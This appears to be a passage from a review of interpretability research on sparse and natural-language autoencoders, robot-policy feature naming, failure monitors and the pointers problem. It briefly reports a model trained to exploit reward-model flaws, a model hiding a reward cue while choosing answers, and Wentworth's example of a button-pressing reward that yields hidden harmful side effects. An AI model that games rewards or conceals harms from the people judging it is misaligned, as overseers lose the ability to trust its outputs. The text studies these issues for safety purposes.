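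Some studies have used sparse autoencoders to examine agents trained with reinforcement learning. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Tan, Zhao and colleagues trained a small transformer, first by imitation of scripted moves and then with rewards, to put shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. One feature was active when the agent began by putting a circle into bucket 1. That move worked about half the time, as one would expect if the agent was testing a rule.

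The researchers also grouped features that were each at least 80% precise for a given concept. Each bucket's group covered every decision involving that bucket, but when at least one feature in the group was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time on average. The bucket features aren't very surprising, because the researchers had also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores. They don't report a comparison with a random dictionary.

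### Descriptions in ordinary language

A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with text. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues). One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description z. Another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation R(z). Training minimises

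‖h − R(z)‖²

Both models start as copies of the one under study, so in this form the method doesn't apply to a network like the Sokoban agent's. The researchers first trained both models on summaries of text, because without this step the verbalizer produced nonsense. They then trained the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it more for smaller reconstruction errors. The final reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance.

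The descriptions have suggested explanations that nobody had thought to test. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, so the researchers looked for faulty training examples and found some that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

In another test, AI agents had to find out why a model behaved strangely. Its developers had trained it to exploit known flaws in a reward model, a network that scores answers during training. Agents with natural language autoencoders could identify this cause without seeing the training data, but sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

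Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description could change behaviour. They told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward and then asked it for an odd number. It usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, reconstructed the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. But the original behaviour was sensitive to small details and did not appear in the public version of the model. In a rhyming test, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description worked only about half the time.

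The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model has just processed. Broad themes are more reliable than specific details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. A researcher can check claims about the text against the text, but can't check claims about the model's internal processing this way.

The reward helps explain the false claims. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. For example, "the maze where the mouse heads for the corner" could pick out the right maze even if the mouse is heading for cheese near the corner.

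*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this effect by making one claim in each description false. The altered descriptions still identified the right activation among 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, versus 95.0% for the originals. The false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for substituting a description of another activation. Training on reconstruction therefore does very little to discourage such false claims.

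Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. But in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased in three families of open models. They reduced the increase by training descriptions to distinguish whole distributions of possible activations.

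Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for true claims about the text and a penalty for false ones. Using these for only the last 50 training steps made the descriptions more accurate, but using them for longer made the descriptions vague. They also found that more training can make descriptions less useful. Scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 steps, but after that the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

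In one test, Bazzani and Mossing tried to determine from a model's activations whether it had used a misleading hint to reach a wrong answer. Training longer or using activations from more layers did not improve the results. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, researchers will still need to remove the hint and see whether the answer changes.

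### MIND, a procedure from names to interventions

Ahmed and colleagues combined several of these tests in a procedure called MIND, which they used to study robot failures. They settled on a list of concepts before examining any features. Some concepts describe the scene, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the next action, such as "gripper closes". In simulation, the software labels every frame with the concepts that apply to it.

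The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations at each token separately. They named a feature after a concept if the feature was active at least 50 times, the concept was true in at least 90% of the frames where the feature was active (precision), and the feature was active in at least 5% of the frames where the concept was true (recall). If several concepts qualified, they chose the one with the highest recall. The name then had to meet the same standards in at least five new attempts, with no single attempt supplying more than half of the cases.

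Finally, the researchers clamp features named for actions, holding them at a fixed value while the robot moves. They set it to 1.5 times the highest value recorded when they trained the autoencoder, and check whether the arm makes the movement each feature is named for.

In OpenVLA, another robot network, the names of 15 to 31 action features and 13 to 28 scene features, depending on the set of tasks, still fit when the robot started from new positions. No names still fit for neurons, random directions or the features of an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of the network. Clamping worked for 12 of 14 movements, raising the share of steps in which the robot moved in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other features or random directions never raised that share by more than 8 percentage points. These comparisons matter because the clamp deliberately pushes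 values beyond the recorded range.

A second autoencoder trained from a different random seed shared 81–83% of the named features. This is encouraging, but the figure excludes unnamed features. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), more than nine in ten sampled features had no name, so names could not be compared between seeds.

On π0.5, clamping moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Clamping the feature named for movement in the +x direction reduced the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. Probes trained with labels pointed the same wrong way, so the autoencoder was not at fault. A simple formula shows how a feature can predict an action and still push against it. Suppose a later layer computes the movement as

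a = 2z − h

where z and h normally both equal the intended movement. Then a = h, and h predicts the movement perfectly. But if a researcher raises h by 1 and leaves z alone, the movement falls by 1. The mechanism in π0.5 may be different, but a name that passes every test on recorded data can still mislead someone who wants to control the robot.

Ahmed and colleagues also dispute Swann and colleagues' conclusion that most sparse features in these robot networks were memorised, responding only to particular attempts or scenes. Ahmed's team reports that Swann's team classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 on OpenVLA. Ahmed's team attributes this result to the method, because Swann's team averaged all the tokens in a frame before training the autoencoder and did not test its names for the features on new attempts.

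Both criticisms are reasonable, but MIND's numbers don't show that most features are general. At most 59 of the 16,384 features in its OpenVLA autoencoder kept their names, which is also fewer than one in 200. The two counts measure different things, since a feature can be general without matching a concept on the list. MIND shows that OpenVLA has some general features that affect its actions, but it doesn't show what most of the others do.

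The named features were also useful for detecting failures in simulation. On π0.5, a monitor that used them caught 99% of failures with false alarms on 3% of successful attempts, compared with 95% and 6% for a monitor that used the full activations. On a physical robot, the main monitors did not clearly beat chance, partly because the operator stopped failing attempts early.

Explaining the failures was harder. The written diagnosis gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 failures on OpenVLA. Some explanations, such as that the network never represented the bowl as grasped, also depend on features staying inactive. A feature with a recall of 5% is inactive in 95% of the frames where its concept is true. Several features can share a name, which improves coverage, but their inactivity is still weak evidence that the information is absent. On the physical robot, linear probes found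 every concept, including those that no feature was named after.

These robot results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. OpenVLA and π0.5 learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, and Ahmed and colleagues describe no reward-based training. The procedure could be used on a game-playing agent, since it needs only activations, labelled situations and a way to clamp features. It is unknown whether as many feature names would pass the tests there.

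### Goals and rules that refer to learned features

Suppose an engineer wants a robot arm to stop whenever a person is within reach. If a sensor detects this, the rule can refer to the sensor's signal directly. If "person within reach" is a learned feature, the engineer first has to find it, then check that it still works with unfamiliar clothing, poor light or a person seen from behind. The rule also has to act on the feature correctly. In π0.5, the sign of the "+x" feature is reversed, so raising it to move the arm away from someone on its −x side would move the arm towards that person.

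Steven Byrnes makes the same point about goals in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), part of a series on the safety of brain-like AI. A programmer may want an AI system to cure Alzheimer's disease, but in a system that learns everything from experience, that goal is a concept somewhere inside a large learned structure, so it is hard to write code that refers to it.

John Wentworth calls a broader version of this the pointers problem. People care about things in the world that they can't always observe, and they think about those things using their own concepts. Somebody who pays to have a name engraved on a spacecraft wants the name to be there, even if nobody can ever check. To give an AI system this goal, engineers have to find what corresponds to it in the system's own model of the world, and a match may not exist.

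Wentworth argues that understanding a goal is different from pursuing it, so people can't rely on telling an advanced system what they mean, even if it understands ordinary language. If training rewards a system for getting someone to press a button, the system may accurately represent the kind of power plant that person wants and still deliver one with harmful side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

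Wentworth is more hopeful about finding the concepts. He suggests that some ways of summarising the world are so useful that most capable learners will arrive at them, an idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. If he is right, many human concepts should have recognisable counterparts inside a trained network, and a good method of matching them would report an error for a concept that has none, such as "ghost".

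The case studies offer some support for this. Sokoban networks trained from different seeds developed similar channels for planning, and AlphaZero's activations contained many human chess concepts although it was trained without human games. But DQN and PPO grouped the same maze differently. Features that recur across networks can also be wrong, since Go programs from separate teams made the same mistake about rings.

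Even if most capable agents learn the same useful concepts, engineers still need to find out which ones drive an agent's behaviour. In Pong, for example, the ball and the opponent's paddle are both natural concepts, and an agent can represent both correctly but rely on the wrong one.
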